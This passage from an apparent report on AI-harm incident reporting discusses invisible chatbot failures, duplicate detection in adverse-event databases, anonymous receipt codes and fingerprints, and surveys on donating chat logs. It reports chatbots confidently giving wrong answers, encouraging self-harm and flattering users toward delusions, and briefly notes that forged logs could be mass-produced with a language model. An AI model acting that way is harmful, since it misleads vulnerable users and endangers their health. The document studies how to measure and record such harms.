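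Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to count such failures. They randomly sampled 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Three AI models tagged each conversation for signs such as a factual error or a frustrated user. Claude Opus 4.6 then used the tags to judge whether each conversation had failed and whether the user had reacted.

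It classed 62,557 of the conversations as failures. In 79% of these the user gave no sign of a problem, in 12% the user objected or otherwise reacted, and in 9% the user caught some problems and missed others. In a typical invisible failure, the chatbot confidently gives a wrong answer and the user accepts it. Ruth's five weeks would count as an invisible failure because she believed the chatbot.

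Most of these failures are not incidents. A wrong date in a school essay, for example, seldom harms anyone. Users may also notice a failure without saying so. In 63% of the sample the user sent only one message, so someone who spotted the mistake and left would look the same as someone who believed it. In longer conversations, where users had a chance to object, 50% of failures were invisible. That figure is probably a better guide to how often people miss a failure, though some of these users may also have noticed and said nothing.

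The classification is uncertain. Opus 4.6 and another model, GPT-5.4, agreed on 94% of the labels in a test (0.84 after correcting for chance), but both worked from the same summary of tags. When they read the conversations instead, their chance-corrected agreement fell to 0.62.

Newer models fail less. Potts and Sudhof gave four of them 2,000 single messages from WildChat, and the failure rate dropped from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10%. They report that most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable, because no user saw the new replies, so none could complain.

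Users were more likely to object when they could check the answer. Among the ten most common subjects, visible failures had the strongest association with software development, where bad code often fails to run. A user who gets advice about a sister's motives has no similar way to check it. A database that relies on voluntary reports will therefore contain more cases of broken code than of bad personal advice, even if the advice does more harm.

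Training does not ensure that people notice problems. In the Finnish survey, 43 of the 55 professionals who had never reported a drug reaction said they would have reported one if they had come across it. Sandberg and colleagues doubted that such experienced people had never seen one.

### Separating harm from use and reporting

Because so much is missing, a rise in reports is easy to misread. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the number of reports combines three things, which can be written as a product:

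reports = exposure × harm per exposure × share reported

Exposure means the number of opportunities for harm, such as conversations on a risky subject. If reports double, any one of the three factors may have doubled.

Their method begins with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, what counts as harm, and over what period. In their main example, they ask how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when US users sought support for it in 2024 and in 2025. They then estimate exposure and harm separately for each year.

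The exposure estimate starts from OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to the estimated number of Americans using any chatbot gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The harm estimate multiplies these by the share of replies that fell short in OpenAI's own tests, which was roughly 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

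Harm therefore grew about 1.7-fold while exposure tripled, so harm per conversation fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating". After allowing for uncertainty, they give that label a weight of 58.6%, against 9.8% for "escalating" (a rising rate of harm) and 31.6% for "unclassifiable". These weights depend on their own rough guesses about how wrong each estimate might be.

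Counts based on news coverage might have led a reader to a different conclusion, that chatbots had become three or four times as dangerous between 2024 and 2025. After duplicates and general articles were removed, the OECD monitor held one individual case of suicide for 2024 and three cases of suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm for 2025, which were counted as four harms.

However, the encouraging fall in harm per conversation depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by OpenAI's failure rates, so harm per conversation fell only because those rates fell. OpenAI measured them on deliberately difficult conversations, and Mengesha and colleagues assumed that the same rates applied to other companies' chatbots. The calculation avoids the problem of under-reporting by relying on OpenAI's assessment of its own chatbots.

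For harms with no such data, an analyst has to compare reports from two periods and assume the share of cases reported stayed the same. If one case in 20 reaches a database in both periods, a doubling of reports still means a doubling of cases.

A new promise of privacy would break that assumption by making people more likely to report. Suppose reports double in the year after a database introduces confidential reporting. If chatbot use grew by 50% and the promise made people a third more likely to report, those two changes would explain the whole increase (1.5 × 1.33 ≈ 2), even if chatbots had become no more harmful. The database's operators could measure the promise's effect by showing it to a random half of visitors at first and comparing how many in each half send a report.

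## Duplicate reports, and how to find them without knowing who reported

The number of reports can also rise because the same event enters a database several times. These duplicates are easy to spot when each record has a name and a date of birth. If a channel removes those details to protect Ruth, it loses the best evidence that two records are about her.

### How one event becomes several records

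The racing heart that made Ruth stop her medication can produce several reports. She reports it to the FDA, and her doctor reports it to the manufacturer, which must forward it. If she was taking two companies' drugs, both companies may send a report. She might also hire a lawyer who files another. Lawyers filed 2.5% of the reports in FAERS, the FDA's drug database, according to *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026). When Ruth later sends in her test results, a clerk may enter them as a new case.

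Companies and regulators then pass the records on. *Individual Case Safety Report Replication* (2022) found that seven drug companies made 7.6 million submissions from 2.5 million versions of case reports over three years, or about three per version. A copy does little harm while it keeps its original case number, but it can look like a new case if the number changes or is lost. The copies can also differ. At the median company, 30% of the recipients of a case's sixth version had missed at least one earlier version.

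### How common duplicates are

The largest collection of drug reports is VigiBase, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs for the World Health Organization. Tregunno, Fink and colleagues (2014), in *Performance of Probabilistic Method to Detect Duplicate Individual Case Safety Reports*, used software to screen VigiBase reports from 2000 to 2010 and flagged 2.5% as suspected duplicates. The screening covered only reports with enough detail to compare, about half of the total according to Kiguba, Isabirye and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases*. The rate was 11% for cases taken from medical journals, where many companies read about the same case and report it separately, and 0.5% for reports from consumers and other non-professionals.

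Panajotovikj and Mestres compared the contents of reports received up to the end of 2025. Removing matches cut VigiBase by 7%, from 42.4 to 39.5 million reports, and FAERS by 23%, from 26.3 to 20.3 million. The FAERS percentage may be too high because their method counted a detail missing from both reports as a match. Nearly half of FAERS reports don't give the patient's sex, so the method may have merged some sparse reports about different people.

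Human reviewers found more duplicates in a smaller sample. In *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* (2025), Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues examined 2,297 FAERS reports that FDA staff had gathered for 12 safety reviews. Of these, 901 (39%) belonged to 237 sets of duplicates, the largest with 21 reports. Keeping one report from each set would remove 664 reports, or 29% of the sample. The share of reports in duplicate sets ranged from none in one review to 94% in another, so a single rate for a whole database is a poor guide to the rate for a particular product.

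The evidence on MAUDE, the FDA's device database, is thinner. Fischer, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Adverse events associated with basivertebral nerve radiofrequency ablation*, collected 201 reports on devices for treating one kind of back pain and had 96 left after removing duplicates. Some of the 105 they removed may have been the same record found in more than one search, because they searched for each device separately and then combined the results.

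Duplicates made up 19% of the candidates that the Agent Incident Registry's curators collected. To find them, Kumar and colleagues looked for shared identifiers, sources and quotations, the same company and date, and similar titles. A curator then reviewed each proposed link. Most of those clues exist only because the registry uses public documents.

### What duplicates do to a comparison

Analysts often screen drug reports with the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which doesn't require them to know how many people used each product. It compares how large a share of one product's reports mention a given event with the share for other products:

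PRR = (a / A) ÷ (c / C)

Here A is the number of reports about the product, and a is the number of those that mention the event. C and c are the same counts for the comparison products. A PRR of 2 means the event makes up twice as large a share of the product's reports as of the comparison products' reports.

Suppose a database holds 200 reports about one chatbot and 2,000 about its competitors, and 2.5% of each group describe delusions. The table shows what happens if each delusion case in one group enters the database three times.

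| What the database holds | Delusion reports, this chatbot | Delusion reports, competitors | PRR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case once | 5 of 200 | 50 of 2,000 | 1.0 (0.4 to 2.5) |
| This chatbot's delusion cases three times | 15 of 210 | 50 of 2,000 | 2.9 (1.6 to 5.0) |
| Competitors' delusion cases three times | 5 of 200 | 150 of 2,100 | 0.35 (0.1 to 0.8) |

Panajotovikj and Mestres flag a product and event when there are at least five reports and the lower end of the interval is above 1. Under that rule, ten duplicate records would create a warning about a chatbot that was no worse than its competitors. The interval also becomes too narrow, because the formula treats 15 records of five people as 15 people. Duplicate reports about the competitors could instead hide a real problem.

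Kiguba and colleagues cite a study of quinine and thrombocytopenia, a shortage of the blood cells that help blood clot. Of 141 FAERS reports, 28 were duplicates, which made the link between the drug and the condition look stronger than it was.

### Matching records by probability

If two records share a detail, that is evidence that they describe the same event, and the evidence is stronger when unrelated records seldom share it. Statisticians express this with two probabilities. The first, m, is the chance that two records of the same event agree on the detail, and u is the chance that two unrelated records agree on it. Each detail that agrees adds this many points to the pair's score:

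log2(m / u)

Each point doubles the odds that two reports describe the same event. Suppose two reports say the trouble began on 3 March. Reports of the same event might agree on the date only 90% of the time, because people misremember and mistype. If dates are spread evenly over a year, two unrelated reports agree one time in 365. The match therefore adds log2(0.9 × 365), or about 8.4 points.

If the database keeps only the month, m rises to perhaps 0.95 but u rises to 1/12, so a match adds only 3.5 points. That is about 29 times weaker as evidence than a match on the exact date. When a detail disagrees, the score changes by log2((1 − m) / (1 − u)), which is −3.3 points for the exact date.

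The next table adds three more details, with invented values of m and u in brackets.

| Detail | Exact record | Points | Coarser record | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the trouble | Date (0.9, 1/365) | 8.4 | Month (0.95, 1/12) | 3.5 |
| Place | State (0.95, 1/50) | 5.6 | Country (0.99, 1/2) | 1.0 |
| Age | In years (0.95, 1/60) | 5.8 | Ten-year band (0.97, 1/6) | 2.5 |
| Type of harm | Category (0.8, 1/10) | 3.0 | Same category (0.8, 1/10) | 3.0 |
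| Total | | 22.8 | | 10.0 |

Suppose Ruth's case is already in a database of 10,000 reports and her sister also reports it. Before anyone compares details, the odds that a given old record is Ruth's are about 1 to 10,000, so a pair needs 13.3 points to reach even odds. If the records contain exact details, a full match gives odds of about 700 to 1 that both describe the same case. If the details are coarser, about seven unrelated reports would match on all four by chance, and the odds are more than nine to one against any one match being right.

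The values that protect Ruth from her manager therefore also hide her from the database's staff. Adding up the points also assumes the details are independent. If one type of harm mostly affects young adults, a match on both age and harm is weaker evidence of a duplicate than the total suggests.

Real duplicates also differ a good deal. In the FAERS sample, the country matched in 97% of duplicate sets and the sex in 94%, but the list of reactions matched in only 29%. Janiczak and colleagues found that all seven details they compared matched in just 16% of sets. Software that requires an exact match on every detail would miss most duplicates.

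### How well vigiMatch works

The Uppsala centre's matching program, vigiMatch, has applied this kind of scoring to VigiBase for more than a decade. A pair of reports scores higher if both name the same rarely reported drug than if both name paracetamol, and a detail missing from either report adds nothing. The program also corrects for drugs and reactions that often appear together.

The older version measured rarity by worldwide figures, which caused serious errors in some countries. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 19,042 reports from one African country. The older version flagged 42,933 pairs, and none of the 15 pairs checked was a real duplicate. Removing every suspected duplicate would have deleted 30% of the country's reports. A drug that is common there but rare elsewhere made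 unrelated reports look like duplicates. A database of AI failure reports could have the same problem after a faulty update, when many strangers report the same behaviour from the same model in the same week.

The new version uses each country's own reporting patterns and learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each kind of evidence. It also extracts dates from the free text, so two reports can match on the day a treatment started as well as the day the reaction began. For the same country, it flagged 409 pairs, and six of the 15 checked were real duplicates.

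Barrett and colleagues measured precision (the share of flagged pairs that are real duplicates) and recall (the share of known duplicates that the program finds).

| | Precision | Recall across test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Older version, drugs | 41% | 24% to 53% |
| New version, drugs | 54% | 40% to 86% |
| New version, vaccines | 92% | 80% to 85% |

Nearly half of the flagged pairs of drug reports are still not duplicates, so the program is better suited to suggesting pairs for review than to deleting records without review. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's user guide, *Deduplication through vigiMatch*, describes the results as suspected duplicates. The centre groups several reports only if the program has flagged every pair among them, and it uses the most complete report to represent the group.

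Barrett and colleagues also show that privacy makes duplicates harder to find. The older program compared patients' initials, but the new one cannot, because VigiBase no longer has them. National centres had confirmed some of the test duplicates using details that they don't share with VigiBase, and even an expert who saw only the VigiBase versions could not have recognised those pairs.

### Comparing the stories themselves

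Software can also compare what people wrote. Janiczak and colleagues used a language model to turn each FAERS narrative into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the lists were. A similarity cut-off of 0.72, where 1 means two lists point in the same direction, caught 96% of duplicate pairs and wrongly flagged 6% of non-duplicate pairs.

Those other pairs mostly concerned different drugs and reactions, which made the task easy. When both reports came from the same safety review, a cut-off of 0.76 caught 92% of duplicates but wrongly flagged 30% of the other pairs. A hundred separate reports of chatbot delusions would form 4,950 pairs, and at that rate about 1,500 would be wrongly flagged. So similar wording, though good evidence of a duplicate across a whole database, is poor evidence among reports of the same kind of harm.

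Editors of the AI Incident Database do a related task when they attach many reports to one incident. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested software that ranks existing incidents by how closely they resemble a new report. They used 3,805 reports on 815 incidents. The right incident was among the top three for 98% of test reports, or 95% when they trained the software on older reports in order of date. When the software used only titles, the figure was 77%.

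This would save editors a lot of searching, but every test report belonged to an incident already in the database. The software always produces a ranking, even for an event that nobody has reported before, so an editor still has to decide whether the top match is the same event. The test reports were also mostly public documents such as news articles, which tend to repeat the same names and places, so Ruth's account with the names removed would be much harder to match to an incident.

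### Why chatbot cases are prone to duplication

Allan Brooks answered the Human Line Project's questionnaire, spoke to journalists, sued OpenAI and gave his chats to a researcher. Someone tallying reports carelessly could count him as four cases. Because he used his own name throughout, anyone can see that the records are about one man.

Ruth's records would be harder to connect. She might press the feedback button under three replies, send her chat log to a university and fill in a support group's form. Her sister might fill in the form for relatives, and a newspaper might run Ruth's story with her name changed. The reports may also give different dates. Ruth might say the trouble began with the chatbot's first strange reply, while her sister might date it from the week Ruth stopped sleeping.

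Separate cases can also look alike. The same model may praise two people in the same month, in much the same words, for a secret discovery. If staff wrongly merge their reports, one person's harm is left out of the count and out of any two-channel estimate of the total.

### Case numbers and receipt codes

The simplest remedy for duplicate reports is a case number. Kiguba and colleagues recommend giving each drug report a worldwide number that stays the same when the report is passed on. In MAUDE, follow-ups keep the original report's number, and the FDA also records whether a hospital or importer has sent it a separate report of the same event.

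Case numbers can link the wrong reports when organisations choose them carelessly. Barrett and colleagues found that only about 76% of the links they made through case numbers were correct, partly because different countries use similar plain numbers. They then accepted only numbers that began with a recognised code, such as "GB-". Case numbers also can't link reports that two people make independently. *Disproportionality analysis of adverse event reporting with aspirin, statins, and their co-exposure* describes a common way to clean FAERS data, which is to keep only the latest report under each case number. That removes old versions of Ruth's report but leaves her doctor's report, which has a different number.

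A receipt code extends the idea to anonymous reporters. When Ruth submits her report, the website shows her a long random code once and asks her to save it. She can later use the code to read any questions from the staff and add her doctor's letter to the same case, without giving them her email address.

The code has to be long, because a computer could try all one million six-digit codes. Sixteen random digits give ten million billion possibilities. Ruth should also get a separate case number to quote to other organisations, because if she gave her lawyer or the AI company the receipt code, they could open her file.

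A receipt code is useless if the reporter loses it, and someone recovering from a crisis easily might. Anyone who finds the code on a shared computer can read the correspondence. If Ruth quotes her case number in a complaint from her chatbot account, the company learns that the anonymous report with that number is hers.

### Fingerprints of a conversation

Two copies of the same log contain the same sentences, so software can match them without knowing who sent them. A database can store the output of a hash function instead of the sentences themselves. A hash function turns a text into a short string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the text.

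The channel can detect near-identical logs by ignoring capitals and punctuation, dividing each log into overlapping runs of, say, eight words, and hashing each run. A single hash of the whole log would no longer match if Ruth changed one comma. A 100-word passage has 93 eight-word runs. If Ruth replaces her sister's name once in the middle, she changes eight of them, and the other 85 still match. If she removes a name every eight words, almost none will match. Paraphrasing or translating the log would also prevent matches, as would many errors in text copied from screenshots.

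Ordinary hashes also let people test guesses about the hashed text. Someone who suspects that the log contains "I stopped taking my" followed by a drug and a dose could hash that phrase with every combination of 2,000 drug names and 20 doses. A laptop can check all 40,000 combinations in well under a second. The AI company doesn't need to guess, because it could hash the conversations on its servers and look for matches.

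A keyed fingerprint mixes a secret key into the calculation, so an outsider who obtains the fingerprints can't test guesses against them. Whoever holds the key can still test guesses, so the AI company must not have it. The results of matching also need protection, because if the website told people that a log was "already in our database", a company or a suspicious manager could submit a conversation and learn whether Ruth had reported it.

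Thousands of unrelated conversations may match because they contain the same crisis-line message or a popular prompt copied from the internet, so the software should ignore passages that appear in many logs. Fingerprints also can't link a log to a report that doesn't quote it, such as her sister's account.

### Matching before deleting names

An intermediary, an independent body that receives reports and removes identifiers, could compare reports while it still has the names. If Ruth and her sister both wrote to it, staff would see the same surname, employer and dates. They would give both reports the same random event number, remove the identifiers and pass the reports to researchers. The researchers would know that both accounts described one case without knowing whose it was.

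The table compares how the three methods would handle a second record of Ruth's case.

| Second record | Codes | Keyed fingerprints | Matching by an intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her doctor's letter, sent later | Yes, if she kept the receipt code | No, because it contains no chat | Yes, if the intermediary still has her details |
| The same log, sent to a university | Only if she quotes her case number | Yes, if the university has it checked with the same key | Only if the university shares its reports |
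| Her sister's account | Only if Ruth shares the case number | No, unless she attaches the log | Often, from names and dates |
| A newspaper story under a false name | No | Perhaps, if it quotes a long passage | Perhaps, from the details |

Matching by an intermediary catches the most duplicates, but people must trust one body with everything. It also fails if the intermediary deletes Ruth's name after a month and her sister writes after three, because there is no name left to compare. The intermediary could keep a keyed fingerprint of Ruth's email address, but that would only help if she wrote again from the same address. Keeping the names in a separate, locked file for a fixed period would catch more duplicates, but it would also give a thief more to steal.

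Once staff have found duplicates, they should link them and keep them all. Kiguba and colleagues describe a master report that lists the report numbers of the others, which stay in the database so that someone can check the decision. Keeping every report has an added benefit for chatbots, because Ruth's log and her sister's account contain different evidence. It also lets staff separate two people's reports if they were merged by mistake.

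### Forged logs and organised campaigns

Matching logs show that two reports contain the same conversation, but that conversation may be fake. Anyone can type an invented conversation into a document, and an exported chat file is plain text that its owner can edit. A competitor or an angry user could have a language model write 100 different false logs, which would not match each other. Anonymous reporting makes this easier because staff can't see that one person sent all the logs.

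A sudden wave of similar reports should prompt a closer look, but it doesn't prove fraud, since a bad update would cause one too. Recording every visitor's internet address would help catch fraud, but it would break the website's promise of anonymity. Someone could also abuse the matching process by copying a real log, adding absurd passages and submitting it, so that staff merge the two and start to doubt the original.

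The company could settle most doubts about whether a log is genuine by checking it against its own records, but asking it about Ruth's log would reveal that she had complained. Ruth could instead give an intermediary a shared link to the chat. Such links are hard to fake, and she could turn hers off once the intermediary's staff had read the chat. The company might still see that someone had shared and viewed it.

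Digital signatures would make it unnecessary to ask the company about each case. Each exported message would carry a code that only the company can produce and anyone can check. If the company signed the whole log at once, the signature would become invalid when Ruth removed her sister's name. If it signed each message separately, along with the message's position in the conversation, Ruth could withhold the messages about her sister and still prove that the others were genuine and in order. To remove only a name from a message, she would have to withhold that message from the public copy or let the intermediary check the original first.

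A valid signature would show that the chatbot sent the replies but not that the user believed them, because someone can act out a breakdown and obtain a genuine log. A database could therefore record separately whether the conversation has been confirmed and whether anyone, such as a doctor or relative, has confirmed the harm. It could accept Ruth's report before either check is complete and leave unconfirmed cases out of its comparisons between chatbots.

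## Surveys and field trials of asking people for their conversations

Case numbers, fingerprints and signatures are useful only if people hand over their conversations, and how many do depends heavily on what the request involves. In a Swiss experiment, 92% of participants agreed with one click to donate a short chat about politics. Two other projects asked people for their real chatbot histories, and 27% and 17% of those eligible sent them. The participants were general users, and many were paid. Ruth would be reporting harm without payment, so these results apply to her only indirectly.

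### What users believe about their privacy

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Of these, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, a larger share than for emails or social media posts. On average, participants doubted that their conversations would stay private. Even so, 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 13% legal matters, so what people say about privacy is a poor guide to what they will type.

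Their doubts are reasonable. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared providers' practices and found that all of them reserve the right to have people read conversations, but only Google warns users of this in the chat interface. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States. Advertisers receive counts of views and clicks and do not see the conversations, but PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* questions whether users know this. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy, so it stands to benefit from that headline.

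Users often have only a vague idea of where their words go. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, questioned ten computer science students. Seven were worried or unsure about what happens to a message after they send it. One believed that ChatGPT stores sensitive details forever and that a stranger could extract them with the right question. Another said she never saw any result of the data collection, so it didn't feel as if anyone was using her data. Most chatbot users probably know less about this than computer science students do.

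### Whether the recipient matters

Tran and colleagues also tested which conditions make sharing acceptable. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which someone had shared their ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate and how concerning each one was. The scenarios varied at random in seven ways, including the recipient, which could be a big technology company, a hospital, a government agency, an insurer, a university researcher or a charitable foundation.

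The recipient, the purpose, the type of conversation and the country made no detectable difference. The purposes included "studying the risks of AI to society", which is close to what an incident database does, and personalising advertisements. Only asking for consent, anonymising the conversations and removing personal information clearly helped.

People may still care who reads their chats. Participants judged sharing that had already happened, whereas Ruth would be deciding whether to send her data. Tran and colleagues suggest that participants may have objected to the sharing whoever received the data, which would hide any preference between recipients.

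People who can set their own terms do seem to care who uses their data. *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (Alizadeh and Gilardi, 2025) found that 67% of participants were willing to sell their X data to researchers. Among those who refused, the most common worry was who would use the data, at 60%. Posts on X are mostly public already, so people might be more selective about private chats. None of these studies asked about sending a conversation to an incident database.

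### Consent with one click

Wildemann and Ambach (2026), in *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, built a chatbot that answers questions about Swiss ballot initiatives. After people had used it, the researchers asked them to donate their anonymised chats to train an open-source AI model. Participants saw one of four versions of the request:

- a short text with a choice to donate or decline
- the same choice with a visual label summarising the model's origin, data sources and privacy protections
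- a dashboard for choosing what to share, for which purposes, where to store it and for how long
- both the label and the dashboard

Of the 205 people in the analysis, 188 (91.7%) agreed to donate their conversations. The rate varied only from 90.0% to 93.3% between versions. Participants learned only afterwards that the donation was simulated and that the software had stored no conversations, so their decisions are better evidence than answers to a hypothetical question. The decision was still easy, because most had asked only two or three questions about politics, and some of those who explained their choice said the chat contained nothing personal.

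Wildemann and Ambach conclude that neither the label nor the dashboard affected donation. Only 17 people declined, so the evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The results are compatible with the dashboard doing anything from roughly halving the odds of donating to quadrupling them. The label did not make people feel noticeably better informed, so it was a poor test of whether openness helps.

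The dashboard is more useful for what it revealed about people's terms. Of the 102 people who used it:

- 73.5% offered full conversations, including the chatbot's answers
- 67.6% allowed academic research only
- 68.6% wanted storage in Switzerland or the EU
- 59.8% wanted deletion once the research purpose was fulfilled

People were willing to share much of the text of their conversations but wanted strict limits on its use. An incident database could therefore accept whole logs for research and ask separately before sending one to an AI company. The results probably overstate the public's willingness to donate, because about half the sample came from LinkedIn, university networks and personal contacts. Older people were less likely to donate, and people with more education were more likely to.

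### How data donation works

In data donation, people obtain the records that a company holds about them and give a copy to researchers. It usually takes four steps:

1. The user asks the company for a copy of their data.
2. The company prepares an archive, and the user downloads it.
3. The user, or software on the user's device, removes anything that should stay private.
4. The user uploads what is left, and often answers a survey.

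In Europe, people have a legal right to obtain their own data, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used this right to collect chat histories from 300 people. Besides the chats and their timestamps, a ChatGPT archive can include the user's name, phone number and email address, a list of shared conversations, ratings of replies, and uploaded files. Participants had to share their conversations, but everything else was optional. A user who sent the whole archive without looking inside might also send their phone number and any of their employer's invoices they had uploaded.

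People can drop out at each step, so *Opting in but not Donating?*, a paper on Google Search histories and the 2025 German election, treats agreeing to donate and donating as separate stages. The table shows how many people reached each stage in two projects that collected chatbot conversations. The ChatGPT figures come from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), and those for Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, come from *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025).

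| Stage | ChatGPT histories | Character.AI chats |
|---|---|---|
| Entered | 4,600 answered the screening questions | 2,836 enrolled |
| Eligible | 2,884 | 1,417 |
| Finished the survey | No separate figure | 1,131 |
| Sent conversations | 767 | 237 |
| Share of eligible people who sent them | 27% | 17% |

In the Character.AI project, 80% of eligible people finished the survey, but only 21% of those who finished sent their chats, despite a $20 bonus. Most of the people who dropped out therefore did so when the researchers asked for their conversations. The figures don't show how many people objected to sharing and how many found the export too much trouble.

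A second request suggests that effort and inattention matter a good deal. Sehgal and colleagues asked the 767 ChatGPT donors for a much less intimate file, the list of paid studies they had completed on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Only 425 (55%) sent a usable one. Privacy concerns are unlikely to explain all the missing or unusable files, since all 767 had already shared their chats.

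The donors in the table had to export and upload a much longer and more personal record, while the Swiss participants only had to press a button. The gap between 92% in Switzerland and 17% to 27% here therefore does not simply measure how far people's behaviour falls short of what they say they will do.

### Who sends their chats

In *The Rise of AI Companions*, people with lower well-being and those who disclosed more to chatbots were more likely to send their chats, while heavier users were less likely to. It is therefore unclear whether someone like Ruth would donate, since she was unwell and had confided a lot but had also used the chatbot heavily for five weeks. If heavy users are generally less willing to donate, a collection of donated chats will contain too few of the long conversations in which gradual failures develop.

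In the second request by Sehgal and colleagues, people who sent their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as often as those who didn't, with about 0.25 and 0.26 conversations a day respectively. But everyone asked had donated before, so the people least willing to share had already dropped out.

None of these projects recruited people because a chatbot had harmed them. The researchers who collected logs through a support group did, but nobody knows how many harmed people heard the request and declined. Harm could make people more willing to share their logs, because they want an explanation or want to protect others, or less willing, because the logs record a painful time. Donation rates among paid volunteers can't show which effect is stronger.

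### What people leave out when they can answer anonymously

Results from Sehgal and colleagues suggest that letting people describe their experience anonymously, instead of asking for their logs, would miss a lot. They asked 2,500 Prolific workers whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study. Some answered directly. The others received lists of statements and reported only how many were true, so nobody could tell which ones applied to them. The researchers estimated AI use in that group by comparing the counts for lists with and without the statement about AI.

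The direct question put AI use in studies at 11.3% and the anonymous method put it at 14.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers could match the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers to their studies, and 68.4% of these workers had used ChatGPT for at least one study. All 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly, as did about 63% of a follow-up sample from the survey. If the 68.4% rate held for those weekly users, the overall rate would be about 43% even if nobody else had ever used AI for a study.

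The two groups differ in other ways, and some people may have forgotten a single question they asked two years earlier. Still, hiding people's answers made little difference, while their logs contained far more than they reported. If Ruth filled in an anonymous form without her log, she might unintentionally leave out just as much.

The same research reused chat histories that the 767 people had given to an unrelated study. The later consent form said that the researchers might use a coded identifier to connect responses to "prior research records", but it did not specifically mention linking the Prolific records to those chats. The link revealed 61 cases in which someone had used ChatGPT although a study's instructions prohibited AI. The university's ethics board approved the work, and the paper gives totals without naming anyone. But donors who had broken a rule might not have expected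 chats they gave to one study to reveal it in another. A reporting channel would need to state plainly which other records it may connect to a transcript.

### Removing details before sending

Projects differ in who sees the original conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) collected histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, using a script in the participant's browser to remove names, email addresses, the account profile and other direct identifiers before upload. *The Rise of AI Companions* let people review and redact their Character.AI chats on their own devices. Both methods reduce what donors have to trust the researchers with.

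In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 36 students uploaded their full ChatGPT histories to a secure server, which held the originals until the team anonymised them. Researchers saw only the anonymised versions. The project kept no link between a history and its donor, so it could not delete a student's history later on request. Participants in *How People Use ChatGPT* can withdraw. A receipt code could let a user withdraw without giving their name.

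On-device filtering might encourage people to take part because the original conversation never leaves their control, or discourage them because it adds work. No trial here randomly assigned people to donate with or without a filter, so its effect on participation is unknown. Comparing the 17% and 27% above would not show it, because the projects used different apps and made different requests.

Filtering can also damage the evidence. Suppose Ruth removes most of the third week because it is about her sister. The chatbot might then seem to jump from praising her spreadsheet to warning her about a conspiracy. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) describes CANDOR, a donation system that lets people choose which services, types of data and dates to share. It stores those choices with the archive, so researchers can tell what someone withheld from what never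 existed. CANDOR would not show which sentences Ruth had cut from the weeks she shared. A marker in place of each deleted message would show where she made cuts.

Even unfiltered exports can cover very little time. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) collected Character.AI and Replika chats from 130 people, but only 63 had usable timestamps. The median length of those 63 histories was 0.1 days, or a little over two hours, so at least half the people had sent something close to a single sitting. A few very long histories raised the average to 92 days. The researchers also read and removed 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-play. An incident database would need the same check, because a character's paranoid speech in a story can look like a user's delusion.

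### The WildChat bargain

WildChat, the public collection from which Potts and Sudhof drew their sample of invisible failures, gave users free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish their de-identified conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024 it collected 1,039,785 conversations, far more than any of the donation projects above.

The trade worked partly because it took almost no effort. People did not have to request an archive, wait for it or decide afterwards whether to share it. They also agreed before they knew what they would say. When Ruth asked for help with a spreadsheet, she could not have guessed that she would later write about her medication, but consent given on the first day would have covered both conversations.

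De-identification did not remove all personal information from the text. According to an analysis cited by Tran and colleagues, users share email addresses, health conditions, passport numbers and locations in open collections of this kind, including WildChat. Another collection, ShareGPT, went offline after social security numbers and other personal details turned up in it.

WildChat is also a poor source of cases like Ruth's. Its conversations are single sessions from anonymous users, so researchers cannot follow one person over several weeks or ask what happened next. People who knew that strangers would read their chats may have taken their most private questions elsewhere. Offering help in exchange for permission to publish chats is a good way to find common errors in large numbers, but it would be unsuitable for people in distress, who might accept publication because they need the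 help.

### Privacy panels inside chatbots

Redaction aids could help people notice what they are about to share. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) tested one on the same ten students. The students used a simulated ChatGPT in two sessions for tasks that contained invented personal details, such as summarising emails and searching contracts. They did not know the study was about privacy.

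In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a message containing a name, email address, phone number, physical address, social security number or date of birth. The student could replace each one with a label or a fake value. For addresses and birth dates, the panel could also keep only a general version, such as the year. The student could ignore the panel and send the message unchanged.

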